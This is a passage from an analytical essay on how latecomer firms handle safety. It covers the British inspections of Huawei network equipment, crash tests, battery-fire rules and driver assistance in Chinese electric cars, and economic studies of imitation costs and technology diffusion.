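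Huawei, founded in 1987, started by reselling imported telephone exchanges. It then developed its own and sold them first in small Chinese towns that foreign suppliers neglected. Its Chinese rival ZTE grew in a similar way. *Catch-up cycles and changes in industrial leadership* (Lee and Malerba, 2017) cites Chinese telecoms as a case where public policy opened a window of opportunity. By the late 2010s Huawei was the world's largest maker of network equipment and one of the leaders in 5G, so it had already caught up when the British inspectors examined it.

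### Why equipment that works together can still be insecure

Common standards made this kind of entry much cheaper. A mobile standard specifies the messages that pass between phones, masts and exchanges, so a newcomer could make one type of equipment, such as a base station, and sell it to an operator whose customers used other companies' phones. Without a standard, the newcomer would have had to supply a whole system or persuade an established rival to share its designs. With one, it knew exactly what its product had to do, although it still had to license patents, and suppliers kept some connections inside the network proprietary.

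The standard specifies much less about how the software should do it. Suppose a message contains a name of up to 100 characters, and two base stations each set aside memory for 100. Both handle correct messages in the same way. If an attacker sends 200 characters, the station with well-written software rejects the message, while the one with badly written software copies the extra characters over neighbouring memory, which may let the attacker take control. An ordinary test of whether the equipment works together would not reveal the difference.

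Operators quickly notice if a base station cannot connect calls, so no supplier can leave out that function. But a security flaw may stay hidden for years, so much of network security is an add-on safety measure, even in equipment that follows the standard perfectly.

Security flaws can also come from the standard itself. GSM required a phone to prove its identity to the network but not the reverse, so an eavesdropper could set up a fake mast. Every manufacturer that followed GSM correctly, whether leader or latecomer, inherited this weakness until the next generation of standards corrected it.

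### What the British inspectors found

The Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) opened in Banbury, Oxfordshire, in 2010. Huawei owned it, but its staff needed a high level of British security clearance, and the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of the intelligence agency GCHQ, approved its programme of work. The head of the NCSC chaired an oversight board, with a Huawei executive as deputy chair, and the accounting firm Ernst & Young checked each year that the centre could operate independently of Huawei's headquarters. The centre had 38 staff at the end of 2018. It completed 27 product evaluations in 2017, 39 in 2018 and 42 in 2019.

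Programmers write source code, which other software converts into the binary file that runs on a machine. Early on, the inspectors could not confirm that the source code they had examined matched the software running in British networks, because Huawei could not reliably rebuild the same binary from the same source, according to the HCSEC Oversight Board's *Annual Report 2018* (2018). Huawei's headquarters had also been sending them only part of the source code, but sent complete packages by the end of 2017. The board said it could give "only limited assurance" that Britain had dealt with the risks.

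The HCSEC Oversight Board's *Annual Report 2019* (2019) was harsher, describing "serious and systematic defects" in Huawei's software engineering and security. Much of its evidence came from two versions of the software for a 4G base station. The earlier one contained 70 full copies of OpenSSL, a widely used encryption package, in four different versions. Huawei had cut this to six copies in the later one, which still appeared to contain code with ten publicly known OpenSSL flaws, some dating back to 2006.

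OpenSSL is a security protection that anyone may copy for free, and the volunteers and companies that maintain it publish corrections when someone finds a flaw. Keeping copies up to date still takes additional work, because a company with dozens of scattered copies has to find and correct every one. Huawei did not have the records to do so.

The inspectors also looked for functions that copy data without checking whether it fits, which Huawei's own rules prohibited. In the software for a circuit board that handled traffic from outside, about 11 per cent of direct calls to one family of memory-copying functions still used the unsafe kind, as did 22 per cent of those to a family that copies text. In some places, programmers had redefined a safe-sounding function name to mean the unsafe version. The board thought some developers might be hiding bad practice rather than correcting it.

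Huawei seems to have known what secure coding required, since it had written rules for it, made them mandatory in 2013 and bought tools to check for violations. Lee and Malerba observe that the organisational side of production is often the hardest part for a latecomer to replicate, and Huawei seems to have found it easier to spread its rules than to get staff to follow them routinely. Gan's model leaves out this gap between knowledge and practice.

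### The $2 billion promise

Huawei accepted the criticism and promised to spend $2 billion over five years on changing how it developed software. That is $400 million a year, less than 3 per cent of what the company spent on research and development in 2018. The Oversight Board called the $2 billion "no more than a proposed initial budget for as yet unspecified activities".

A year later, the HCSEC Oversight Board's *Annual Report 2020* (2020) described several improvements. The inspectors had matched eight product builds to their source code, compared with one before. Huawei had fixed most of the specific faults identified in earlier quality reports. By the end of 2019, Huawei and the operators had also updated or replaced 17 per cent of the circuit boards that ran an outdated operating system, on which a single flaw could compromise everything else on the board.

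However, the inspectors found critical flaws in a Huawei fixed-line broadband product that had already been through the improvement programme. Huawei patched them on time, but the patch added a command that could switch off other layers of protection. The board saw "no sign of genuine transformation" and could not tell whether Huawei was changing as a company or just repairing what it sold to Britain.

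The NCSC attributed the 2019 rise in reported flaws to better inspection and a few badly written components, so the rise is not good evidence that the products had become worse.

By the end of 2020, Huawei and the operators had fixed, replaced or retired about three quarters of the outdated boards, according to the HCSEC Oversight Board's *Annual Report 2021* (2021). Huawei had also corrected every flaw that the centre reported in 2020. The Oversight Board still found no overall improvement in the quality of Huawei's software engineering. Inspection was therefore much more effective at getting Huawei to repair known faults than at getting it to stop producing new ones.

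### Bad code and back doors

A back door is a hidden way into a system, put there on purpose. The NCSC attributed the defects in Huawei's products to poor engineering and did not believe that Chinese state interference had caused them. It warned that many different attackers could exploit the defects.

In the 2019 report, the inspectors had not found a back door in Huawei's equipment, but they could not yet match most of the code they read to the code in use. A careful saboteur could also disguise a back door as an ordinary mistake, so code alone may not reveal intent. Huawei (2019) therefore went too far in responding that the report had confirmed its equipment had no back doors.

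Many governments that restricted Huawei were worried about what the company might do under pressure from the Chinese state. Chinese law can require companies to assist the state's intelligence work, and a supplier can change its equipment later through software updates, so inspecting the current code cannot rule out future interference. Huawei might have faced the same restrictions even if its engineering had been flawless.

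### Western suppliers without an equivalent inspection

Huawei's main rivals, Ericsson of Sweden and Nokia of Finland, have not faced a comparable public inspection. The British reports therefore cannot show how much worse Huawei was than they were, or whether it was worse because it entered the industry late. The inspectors compared Huawei with good industry practice, a standard its rivals may not always have met either.

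In December 2018 an expired digital certificate in Ericsson's software cut off mobile data for tens of millions of people in Britain, Japan and elsewhere. In 2004 and 2005 intruders hid software in Ericsson exchanges in Greece and tapped about 100 phones, including the prime minister's. These two incidents are some evidence of weaknesses in Ericsson's code, but they do not show how common such weaknesses were.

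The British government seems to have thought the problem extended beyond Huawei. It introduced a telecoms security law covering equipment from all suppliers, and the Oversight Board expected the law to improve every supplier's security.

### An industry scheme for every supplier

The GSMA, the mobile operators' trade association, and 3GPP, the body that writes mobile standards, created the Network Equipment Security Assurance Scheme (NESAS) to assess suppliers by a common method. Auditors first examine how a company develops and maintains its products. An accredited laboratory can then run security tests defined by 3GPP on a particular product, as GSMA's *Network Security Equipment Security Assurance Scheme evaluated network equipment products* explains.

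Ericsson, Huawei, Nokia and ZTE had all completed the first stage by August 2020, GSMA announced. Samsung and the American company Mavenir later did so too. GSMA's *Network Equipment Security Assurance Scheme Conformance Results* lists 58 product evaluations between January 2020 and May 2024:

| Supplier | Product evaluations | Evaluations by CAICT, a Chinese government institute |
|---|---|---|
| Huawei | 27 | 6 |
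| ZTE | 16 | 8 |
| Ericsson | 8 | 0 |
| Nokia | 6 | 0 |
| Samsung | 1 | 0 |

The two Chinese companies account for almost three quarters of the evaluations. They had the most to gain from a certificate, because buyers trusted them least. ZTE had the same versions of seven products tested twice, first by CAICT and then by Palindrome Technologies, an American laboratory. The counts don't show whose equipment is safest, because suppliers choose what to submit.

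Passing a NESAS assessment is also limited evidence that equipment is secure. Huawei passed its NESAS process audit in the same year that British inspectors found no overall improvement in its engineering. In December 2020 its 4G base station passed the product tests, although the inspectors had found serious defects in earlier versions of the same product line. Huawei may have improved the product, but the two assessments also examined different things. The British team spent years reading source code and trying to rebuild the software. NESAS auditors check samples of a supplier's evidence and product lines, according to GSMA's *NESAS Audit Guidelines* (2023), and the laboratories run a defined set of tests.

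The trade site Commsrisk pointed out that the GSMA, which had Huawei as a major sponsor, gave few details of the 2020 audits. That is a reason to want more openness, but it is not evidence that anyone altered a result.

Germany built a stricter state certificate on top of NESAS. In July 2025 its cybersecurity agency, BSI, published a new version that adds a systematic search for vulnerabilities. Certification became mandatory in January 2026, according to BriefGlance's *Mavenir Secures First 5G Packet Core Certification Under Germany's BSI NESAS Scheme*. The GSMA's own list has no evaluation later than May 2024, perhaps because suppliers have turned to government schemes or because the list is out of date.

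### Excluding suppliers

The United States put Huawei on a trade blacklist in May 2019 and tightened the restrictions a year later, which cut off much of Huawei's supply of advanced chips. In July 2020 Britain told operators to stop buying Huawei's 5G equipment after the end of that year and to remove it by the end of 2027. The immediate reason was that the National Cyber Security Centre doubted it could still assess products that Huawei would have to redesign without American technology. Britain had not taken this step in 2018 or 2019, despite the poor quality of Huawei's code.

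The European Commission went further in January 2026, proposing that operators across the European Union remove high-risk suppliers' equipment within 36 months. Member states wanted a more flexible deadline (Telecompaper, *EU states call for flexible deadline to remove risky suppliers*). The proposal would also have let the EU designate whole countries as cybersecurity risks. Governments dropped that part at the start of December 2026, reportedly because they feared Chinese economic retaliation, but kept the power to ban or remove individual companies' equipment (Kitson, 2026, *EU withdraws plan to designate countries such as China*).

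Operators have resisted removal because they would bear much of the cost. *EU push to remove Huawei, ZTE gear* (Huang, 2026) reports that the GSMA's research arm put the cost at up to $46 billion, about three times the Commission's figure. The GSMA represents the companies that would pay, so its estimate may be high. Two Austrian operators told Xinhua, China's state news agency, that they would prefer technical security requirements to a ban based on origin (*Austrian operators warn of costs, long timelines*, 2026).

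Excluding distrusted suppliers does not by itself make a network secure. In 2024 American officials disclosed that hackers working for the Chinese state had broken into several large American telecoms companies, which had mostly bought their equipment from Western suppliers.

### Which pressure moved Huawei

Customers pushed Huawei hard on qualities they could see, such as reliability. Huawei tested software in the exact configuration that an operator planned to use, which made the equipment more reliable for that operator. It also maintained many versions of the same product. In 2019 Britain's four mobile operators were using five versions of one 5G base station, and the inspectors had to analyse each separately. This responsiveness to customers probably helped Huawei catch up, but it made security harder to maintain.

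Operators did not always put security first either. One installed a messaging system despite unresolved problems, expecting to upgrade later to a version that HCSEC could evaluate, but had not done so by the 2018 report. This is what one would expect, since the operator would bear only part of the harm from an attack, and its subscribers and the country would bear the rest.

Inspectors achieved more, because they found faults that customers had missed, told the operators about them and checked the repairs. Their influence was limited because Britain was a small part of Huawei's market and a team of about 40 could not supervise a worldwide company. When HCSEC described many of the build problems in 2016, Huawei rejected its findings. The company promised the $2 billion only after the board had publicly lowered its assurance and some countries had begun to exclude Huawei from 5G, so it is hard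 to say how much credit the inspectors deserve.

The threat of exclusion may have helped produce that promise, but exclusion itself made some of the security work harder. American sanctions probably restricted Huawei's access to support for the outdated operating system. They also delayed some of HCSEC's testing equipment and led Huawei to replace American components with others that the inspectors had to analyse from scratch. Once Britain had decided to remove Huawei from 5G, the company could no longer win that business by improving its code.

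A supplier has the strongest reason to improve if it loses sales for bad engineering and can win them back by fixing it. Mandatory certification can create that incentive if its tests are demanding enough to catch the kind of faults HCSEC found by reading the code. A ban based on a company's nationality may help against espionage, but it doesn't create the same incentive, because better engineering would not lift it.

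## Electric vehicles: crash tests, battery fires and driver assistance

Car buyers can look up how a model performed in a crash test, so a carmaker can lose sales over poor safety more directly than Huawei could over bad code. Chinese carmakers entered the industry decades after American, European and Japanese companies, and China now builds most of the world's electric cars. Its companies could copy what others had worked out about protecting people in a collision, but they had much less to copy on battery fires and driver assistance.

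### How electric drive opened the market

A petrol engine has hundreds of moving parts, and established carmakers have spent more than a century learning to make it powerful and reliable. From the 1980s, Chinese companies tried to acquire that knowledge through joint ventures with foreign carmakers. By 2006 they had become good at manufacturing but were still weak at engine design, because their partners hesitated to share design knowledge, according to the Wilson Center's *International Technology Transfer Experiences in China's Electricity and Transport Sectors* (2006).

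An electric motor is much simpler than a combustion engine, and the most expensive part of an electric car is usually the battery. China already had a large industry making batteries for phones and laptops. BYD, now China's largest maker of electric cars, began as a battery company in 1995 and entered the car business in 2003. In Perez and Soete's terms, electric drive opened a window of opportunity, because newcomers no longer needed long experience with engines.

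The Chinese truck market gives some idea of how much the change helped. The five largest makers of conventional trucks have nearly 90 per cent of the whole market but sold less than half of the electric trucks in 2025, according to the International Energy Agency's yearly survey, *Global EV Outlook 2026* (2026). Companies that make no combustion trucks sold almost 30 per cent of the electric trucks.

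Policy also mattered. The central government subsidised electric cars from about 2010 until the end of 2022, and large cities that rationed licence plates made exceptions for them. For several years, subsidies in practice went only to cars with batteries from an approved list of mostly Chinese companies, which shielded battery makers such as CATL from Korean competition. Growing sales made batteries cheaper, which increased sales further. Subsidies, battery skills and scale reinforced one another, so it is hard to say how much each contributed.

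Chinese companies are latecomers in cars but leaders in batteries. In 2025 China produced more than 80 per cent of the world's battery cells and 16 million of its nearly 22 million electric cars. China's electric car exports doubled that year to over 2.5 million, partly because a price war at home had squeezed profits. In the first half of 2026 these exports grew by more than 120 per cent from a year earlier, while total car sales in China fell by over 20 per cent (IEA (2026)).

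### The pollution controls that foreign partners left out

Joint ventures between American and Chinese carmakers are an early test of whether safety measures come with foreign technology. In *Limits to Leapfrogging in Energy Technologies?*, Gallagher (2006) studied the three main ones (Beijing Jeep, Shanghai GM and Chang'an Ford) and found that American technology brought little environmental leapfrogging before the late 1990s.

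The catalytic converter is an add-on safety measure that removes most of the poisonous gases from a car's exhaust. The car drives just as well without one, and most people who breathe the exhaust do not own the car. Western carmakers had long fitted converters at home, but cars made in China generally had none until 2000, when the government made them compulsory. It also banned leaded petrol and adopted emission limits that Europe had introduced in 1992. This was part of the international spread of emission standards, which Perkins and Neumayer (2010) studied statistically in *Does the ‘California effect’ operate across borders?*

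The joint ventures complied without much trouble, so lack of technology had not been the main obstacle. Gallagher concluded that foreign carmakers would not transfer pollution controls until Chinese law required them. The carmakers had a partial excuse, because low-quality Chinese petrol stopped the most advanced catalytic converters from working properly.

Regulators also had a reason to hesitate over strict limits. *China Shifts Gears*, Vos-Saab's (2007) review of Gallagher's book on the same joint ventures, explains that Chinese environmental law treated local and foreign companies alike. Local companies could not have met strict limits, but lax limits gave foreign companies no reason to bring better technology.

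Shanghai GM did more to improve fuel economy and safety, which buyers notice and benefit from, than to clean up exhaust, which mostly helps other people. It put a smaller engine in its Buick saloon after the car became known for using too much fuel. In 2000 it launched a small car with two airbags and anti-lock brakes as standard, a first for a compact car in China.

Electric cars have no exhaust, so leapfrogging to them later replaced an add-on pollution control, the catalytic converter, with a built-in one. People who buy electric cars to save money or get a licence plate also give their neighbours cleaner air, although coal-fired power stations produce some of the pollution elsewhere.

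### From zero stars to five

Chinese carmakers' early attempts to sell in Europe went badly. In 2005 the German motoring club ADAC crash-tested a Landwind, the first Chinese car on sale in Europe, and gave it zero stars out of five. GoAuto's *Zero-star Landwind* (2005) describes the tests as comparable to those of Euro NCAP, which rates new cars for European buyers. An ADAC spokesman said in Just Auto's *Germany Brilliance crash test not brilliant* that Landwind's European sales stopped after the result.

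Two years later, ADAC tested the Brilliance BS6, a saloon meant to compete with established European models. In a frontal crash at 64 kilometres an hour, the steering wheel, dashboard and a front wheel were pushed into the cabin and trapped the driver. ADAC's *Brilliance BS6* (2010) gives the car 12 of 37 points and one star. The model had only an individual approval, without the usual type testing, and ADAC doubted that it met Europe's legal minimum for crash safety.

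The BS6 had front airbags, but they could do little in a cabin that collapsed around them. A carmaker can buy airbags from a supplier, but designing a body that stays rigid around the passengers requires engineers who understand how structures fail. Their knowledge is an example of absorptive capacity.

| Year | Car | Stars out of five |
|---|---|---|
| 2005 | Landwind | 0 |
| 2007 | Brilliance BS6 | 1 |
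| 2008 | Brilliance BS6, redesigned | 3 |
| 2010 | Landwind CV9 | 2 |
| 2013 | Qoros 3 | 5 |
| 2026 | AION UT, Geely E2 and Leapmotor B05 | 5 |

The redesigned BS6 got its three stars just as it went on sale in Germany, according to DW's *First Cars by Chinese Manufacturer Enter German Market* (2008). The Landwind CV9, the first Chinese-made car that Euro NCAP itself rated, still lacked side airbags and electronic stability control, which helps prevent skids (Euro NCAP, 2010). The Qoros 3 was the first car developed in China to get five stars (Euro NCAP, *China's Shining Star*, 2013).

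The stars understate the progress because Euro NCAP keeps making its tests harder. The three cars in the last row earned their stars under the tougher 2026 rules. In the same round, the Cupra Raval, from a Volkswagen Group brand, got four stars with standard equipment and five with an optional safety pack (Euro NCAP, 2026). It protected people in a crash about as well as the Chinese cars did, but its standard version was worse at helping the driver avoid a crash.

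Results still vary between Chinese companies. Several welds on the body of the Dongfeng Box, a cheap electric hatchback, failed in a frontal crash, and the driver's head hit the steering wheel because the airbag had too little pressure. Euro NCAP gave it three stars, the same as a Volkswagen T-Cross in that round. A good rating also doesn't rule out a serious fault. The Autopian's *How Did This Chinese-Built Car Do So Poorly In A Crash Test* describes how the Chinese-built MG 3 kept four stars even though its seat failed in a way Euro NCAP had never seen before.

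### How much exports explain

Much of the improvement probably came from the companies' wish to sell in Europe. Brilliance and Chery both knew that customers would see their test results. Brilliance redesigned its car within about a year of failing. In 2025 a side airbag in Chery's Tiggo 7 failed to protect a child's head in two successive tests, and the car lost its fifth star (Euro NCAP (2025)). Chery redesigned the airbag and got the star back a few months later.

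Some cars sold in other regions do much worse in crash tests. The Neta V, a Chinese electric car sold in Southeast Asia, scored 28.55 out of 100 and received zero stars in the regional test, according to Engine Patrol's *This Chinese crossover just received a zero-star rating from ASEAN NCAP*. But BYD's Dolphin Plus became the first car from a Chinese manufacturer to earn five stars from the Latin American programme (Latin NCAP's *BYD Dolphin Plus* (2024)). Leading Chinese companies can evidently build safe cars for markets that demand less, but not every company does.

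Established carmakers also sell less safe cars where they can. GM Authority's *Chevy Groove Gets Zero Star Rating In Latin NCAP Crash Tests* (2024) reports that the Chevrolet Groove, made in China and sold under an American brand, got zero stars in Latin America. In *Latest Car to Car Crash test demonstrates ‘zero star’ double standard*, Global NCAP accuses Stellantis, the owner of Peugeot, of lower safety standards there. A car's safety seems to depend at least as much on the market it is built for as on whether its maker is a latecomer.

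Exports can explain only part of the improvement in safety, because Chinese brands sold very few cars in Europe before about 2020. China started its own crash-test ratings in 2006, which gave carmakers a reason to make safer cars for the home market. In 2010, Geely bought Volvo Cars, a Swedish company famous for safety. Foreign suppliers also sold Chinese carmakers the same airbags and sensors they sold to other carmakers.

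It is uncertain how well the European results apply to cars sold in China. *The Safest Cars On Sale In Europe Now Are Chinese EVs* (Nedelea, 2025) reports that, according to representatives of several Chinese carmakers, the European versions differ from the domestic ones and typically have a number of improvements. The representatives did not say how much the changes affect safety. To find out, someone would have to buy the Chinese version of a car and put it through the European tests.

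In January 2026 the Chinese government also introduced export licences for battery electric cars, which the IEA interprets as a sign of concern about the reputational risks of unregulated exports. One company's dangerous car can put foreign buyers off every Chinese brand, so careful companies have an interest in stopping careless ones.

### Battery fires

Latecomer carmakers had no proven protection against battery fires to copy, because the leading carmakers were still looking for one. An overheated battery cell can start chemical reactions that produce more heat, a process called thermal runaway. The heat may then spread to neighbouring cells until the whole battery burns. Firefighters find such fires hard to put out, and a car that catches fire in a garage can endanger people nearby.

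Experienced carmakers had serious trouble with battery fire risks. In 2021 General Motors recalled every Chevrolet Bolt it had made, about 142,000 cars, because their batteries, made by the Korean company LG, could catch fire. Hyundai recalled about 82,000 electric vehicles with LG batteries the same year.

Fires are nevertheless rare. Sweden's civil contingencies agency counted 3.8 fires per 100,000 electric and hybrid cars in 2022, compared with 68 per 100,000 cars of all kinds. These rates are fairly reliable because they are based on the number of registered cars, but the electric cars were newer on average and the overall figure includes arson. Tesla reports one fire for every 130 million miles its cars travelled between 2012 and 2022. Neither figure shows whether Chinese latecomers' cars burn more often than other electric cars. Chinese officials have occasionally released fire counts,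 but they did not specify which vehicles were included clearly enough for anyone to calculate a comparable rate.

Many cars from Chinese carmakers use lithium iron phosphate batteries, which store less energy for their weight than nickel-based ones but cost less and withstand more heat before thermal runaway begins. A company that chooses them to save money therefore also gets the extra safety. For a few years from 2017, though, the Chinese government paid larger subsidies for batteries that stored more energy per kilogram, which encouraged carmakers to use the less stable nickel-based type.

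China's first mandatory safety standard for car batteries took effect on 1 January 2021 (TÜV Rheinland, *China*). Its replacement applies to new models from 1 July 2026, and models approved under the old standard have until 1 July 2027 to comply (Ngo, 2025, *China mandates ‘No fire, no explosion’ safety rule for EV batteries*).

| Test | 2020 standard | 2025 standard |
|---|---|---|
| One cell goes into thermal runaway | A warning five minutes before any fire or explosion | No fire or explosion, a warning, and no smoke that harms the occupants |
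| Blow to the underside | No such test | The battery must still protect against fire and explosion |
| Short circuit after 300 fast charges | No such test | No fire or explosion |

吴 (2026) describes the change in the thermal runaway test, and BEST Magazine's *China to implement new EV battery safety standard in 2026* describes the two additional tests. The five-minute warning gave people inside the car time to get out but did not protect a building the car was parked under. The new standard also protects neighbours, because it requires that the battery not burn.

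Regulators tightened the standard after fires continued as the number of electric cars grew, according to *不允许起火爆炸 电动汽车用动力蓄电池安全再升级* (2025), an article in the Chinese motor-industry newspaper 中国汽车报. A standards official quoted in the article says that the tests for outside causes, such as collisions and flooding, match United Nations rules that China took the lead in drafting, as one would expect of a leader.

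*China Sets New 2026 Standards to Prevent EV Battery Fires* reports that CATL and other large battery makers could meet the new requirements before they took effect. The standard therefore mainly forces weaker companies to catch up, which may be expensive. *China Implements 'No Fire, No Explosion' EV Battery Standard*, from the same trade site, says that the impact and fast-charging tests raise costs by 15 to 20 per cent, but the actual increase probably varies a good deal with the battery a company starts from.

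### Driver assistance

Driver-assistance systems steer, brake and accelerate while the driver remains responsible for watching the road. Euro NCAP has rated them separately only since 2020, according to Which?'s *Chinese EV brands gain full marks in latest Euro NCAP crash tests*. In 2024 it rated the assisted driving of the Atto 3, made by the Chinese company BYD, "not recommended", although the car has strong crash-test results for its class, according to Torque News.

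Chinese carmakers competed hard to offer these systems. In February 2025 BYD said it would include them in almost all its models at no extra charge, including one that cost about $10,000. Buyers could easily compare features and prices, but had no good way to judge how a system would handle an unusual hazard.

On the night of 29 March 2025, three university students died in a Xiaomi SU7 on a motorway in Anhui province. Xiaomi, a phone maker, had sold its first car a year earlier. By the company's account, the assistance system was driving at 116 kilometres an hour towards roadworks that had closed the lane. It detected an obstacle, warned the driver and began to slow down. The driver took over about a second later. Two to four seconds after the warning, the car hit a concrete barrier at about 97 kilometres an hour and caught fire.

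The SU7 had five stars in China's crash tests, but those tests use much lower speeds. The failure was mainly in how the system and the driver shared the driving. Drivers are more likely to stop paying attention when a system works well for hours, and a few seconds may not be enough for them to understand what is wrong and react.

In April the Chinese industry ministry told carmakers not to exaggerate what their driver-assistance systems could do and to test software properly before sending updates to customers' cars. In September Xiaomi recalled nearly 117,000 SU7s for a software update because the system might not recognise a hazard or warn the driver adequately in some extreme conditions. The same month, the ministry published a draft mandatory standard, which included performance tests and required checks that drivers were paying attention. The standard was due to take effect in January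 2027, so through 2026 carmakers have worked mainly under the ministry's instructions on advertising, testing and updates.

Tesla, the leader that many Chinese companies were trying to match, had similar problems much earlier. It has sold a system called Autopilot since 2015. In December 2023 it recalled about two million American cars to add stronger warnings for inattentive drivers. The following April, the American road safety regulator reported at least 13 fatal crashes in which drivers had apparently misused the system in ways that Tesla could have foreseen. The Chinese companies could have learned from Tesla's accidents that drivers would trust such a system too much, but they were quicker to copy its product and bold advertising.

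They also copied Tesla's door handles, which lie flush with the body and usually work electrically. If a crash cuts the power, rescuers may be unable to open the doors from outside. Relatives of the people who died in the SU7 asked whether its doors had locked. From January 2027, new models in China must have handles with a mechanical release inside and outside. American regulators began investigating Tesla's handles in September 2025, after parents reported that they could not get back into their cars to reach their children.

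## Statistical studies of imitation costs and the spread of standards

Most of the latecomers in the histories of steel, chips, telecoms and electric cars succeeded, which is largely why people wrote about them. Lee relies mainly on case studies of successful catch-up in East Asia. Perkins and Neumayer (2004), in *The international diffusion of new technologies*, mention a contrasting case, Kenya, whose technology lagged behind that of many countries in Asia and Latin America despite several government initiatives. Korea and Kenya differed in so many ways that comparing them cannot show which difference mattered.

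Studying only successful companies could also give a misleading picture of safety. Suppose 50 of 100 latecomers are careful and 50 are careless, and accidents put half of the careless ones out of business. Two thirds of the survivors would then be careful, although only half of the original latecomers were. The error could go the other way if careless companies grew faster by cutting corners.

Studies with large samples can include failures as well as successes, but they measure only a few things about each case. Economists have estimated what it costs to copy a product, how fast technology spreads and when countries adopt rules. They have much less data on how many people latecomers' technology has harmed.

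### What it costs to copy a product

The best-known estimate of imitation costs is in Mansfield, Schwartz and Wagner's *Imitation Costs and Patents* (1981). They collected data on 48 new products from major companies in the chemical, drug, electronics and machinery industries of the north-eastern United States. Competitors had already copied 34 of them. For the other 14, the innovating companies estimated what copying would cost.

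Mansfield reports in *Microeconomics of Technological Innovation* that imitation cost, on average, about 65 per cent as much as the original innovation and took about 70 per cent as long. The average cost is a poor guide to any particular product, because for about half of the products imitation cost either less than 40 per cent or more than 90 per cent of the original amount.

About one product in seven cost at least as much to copy as to invent. Often this was because making related products had given the innovator know-how that patents do not disclose and rivals could not easily get. One would expect this from Cohen and Levinthal's argument about absorptive capacity.

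Patents gave limited protection against copying. Rivals copied 60 per cent of the successful patented products within four years, and the typical patent raised the cost of copying by only 11 per cent. The increase was about 30 per cent for prescription drugs but 7 per cent for electronics and machinery. For two of the unpatented products, a patent would have made copying cheaper, because the company would have had to publish information it was keeping secret.

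As well as the cost of knowledge, the 65 per cent figure includes the factory, the equipment and the marketing launch, which an imitator usually has to pay for itself. If these made up 40 per cent of the innovator's costs and cost the imitator just as much, the imitator would have spent only 25 on research and development for every 60 the innovator spent. The saving on knowledge alone could therefore be considerably larger than the average suggests.

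### How a safety measure changes the saving

Suppose a leader spends $100 million on a new product and a follower copies it for $65 million, in line with the average that Mansfield and colleagues found. They did not measure safety costs separately, so suppose also that the leader spends another $20 million on an add-on safety measure. The follower's saving then depends on what it does about that measure.

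| What the follower does | Leader's total ($ million) | Follower's total ($ million) | Follower's saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pays the same $20 million | 120 | 85 | 29% |
| Copies the measure for $13 million | 120 | 78 | 35% |
| Pays $30 million because it lacks experience | 120 | 95 | 21% |
| Leaves the measure out | 120 | 65 | 46% |

A follower that buys a chimney filter probably belongs in the first row, because the filter costs about the same whoever buys it. A follower that adopts a published testing method might belong in the second row if it has enough absorptive capacity, or in the third if it does not. A built-in measure would not appear in the table, because the $65 million would already include it.

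The measure adds 31 per cent to the follower's costs and 20 per cent to the leader's. Both would save $20 million by leaving it out, so the follower is not obviously more tempted to do so. But the larger percentage increase matters more if the follower is short of money or competes mainly on price, as many latecomers do.

The same applies to time. If the leader needed 40 months to develop the product, an average imitator would need 28. Six months of safety testing would lengthen the leader's project by 15 per cent and the imitator's by 21 per cent.

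### How fast technology spreads in late-adopting countries

Perkins and Neumayer examined whether latecomer countries switch to new technology faster once they have started. They studied continuous casting of steel, shuttleless looms (which weave cloth faster than older looms), and the digital telephone lines that replaced analogue ones.

For each country, they measured the time from the first use of the technology until it had almost entirely replaced the old one (or, for looms, until it made up more than half of the total). They then used event-history analysis, which medical researchers use to study how long patients survive. It estimates a hazard, in this case the chance that a country reaches the threshold in a given year if it has not done so already. The model is

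hazard = baseline hazard × e^(βx),

where x is a characteristic of the country, such as the year it first used the technology, and β is the estimated strength of its effect. The actual model includes several characteristics at once. A country that had not reached the threshold by 2001, when the data end, still counts as one that had not finished by then. Dropping such countries would make late adopters look too fast, since only the quick ones would be left.

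The last two columns of the table convert the published coefficients into percentage changes in the hazard.

| | Countries | Threshold | Reached it by 2001 | Each year of later adoption | Twice as much capacity at the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continuous casting | 78 | 97% of steel | 52 | +14% | −33% |
| Digital telephone lines | 147 | 99.5% of lines | 64 | +38% | −21% |
| Shuttleless looms | 75 | Over 50% of looms | 30 | +19% | −21% |

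Late adoption and a small existing industry were both associated with a faster switch for all three technologies. Developing countries adopted continuous casting 12 years later than rich ones on average. The hazard rises by 14 per cent with each year of delay, so a 12-year delay multiplies it by about five. For looms the average delay was about two years, so the advantage of adopting late was much smaller.

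These results support Gerschenkron's idea that latecomers gain from tested technology and from having little old equipment. They also fit Tarr's explanation of why Japan switched to new steelmaking methods so quickly. But part of the effect of small capacity may be arithmetic, because a country with 50 steelworks needs 50 managers to agree to install casters before its switch is complete, and a country with one steelworks needs only one.

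The effect of late adoption is also hard to interpret. A country that started in 1985 could learn from earlier users, but it could also buy better and perhaps cheaper machines than a country that started in 1965. The year of adoption reflects both advantages and anything else that changed in those 20 years. The sample excludes countries that never adopted the technology, so the results apply only to latecomers that did.

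Perkins and Neumayer warn that even if developing countries switch to a new technology faster, rich countries may have moved on to the next one by the time the switch is complete.

### What trade and schooling added

Openness to trade generally went with a faster switch. Countries that exported or imported a lot of steel adopted continuous casting faster, and big textile exporters adopted the new looms faster. But textile imports, if anything, slowed the switch, perhaps because foreign competition left local weavers with less money to invest.

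Perkins and Neumayer repeated the analysis with a separate baseline hazard for each income group. The effect of late adoption and small capacity hardly changed, but the effects of steel exports and of general trade on telephone lines were no longer statistically significant. The evidence for latecomer advantage is therefore stronger than the evidence for openness. Foreign investment had no clear effect in the main analysis, although it was measured for the whole country, not just for these industries.

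Secondary schooling made a difference only for looms. Perkins and Neumayer suggest that the other two technologies came with much of the necessary skill built into the equipment. This is encouraging for built-in safety measures, since even a latecomer with little expertise might get them.

All three technologies, however, made production cheaper or the product better, so companies had reasons other than safety to adopt them. The results are little evidence of whether companies would adopt a filter or a test that only adds to costs.

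### Having a technology and using it widely

A country can have a technology long before most of its people use it. Economists call adoption the extensive margin and the amount of use the intensive margin. *Technology Diffusion* (Comin and Mestieri, 2013) gives the example of credit cards, where counting the people who have a card leaves out how often they pay with it. Similarly, many datasets count a company as a computer user even if only one employee has a computer.

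Even after a country has adopted a technology, its lag in use can be measured by counting the years since the United States last had the same amount per person. Uruguay produced as much electricity per person in 1990 as the United States did in 1949, a lag of 41 years. Spain had as many computers per person in 2002 as the United States had in 1989, a lag of 13 years.

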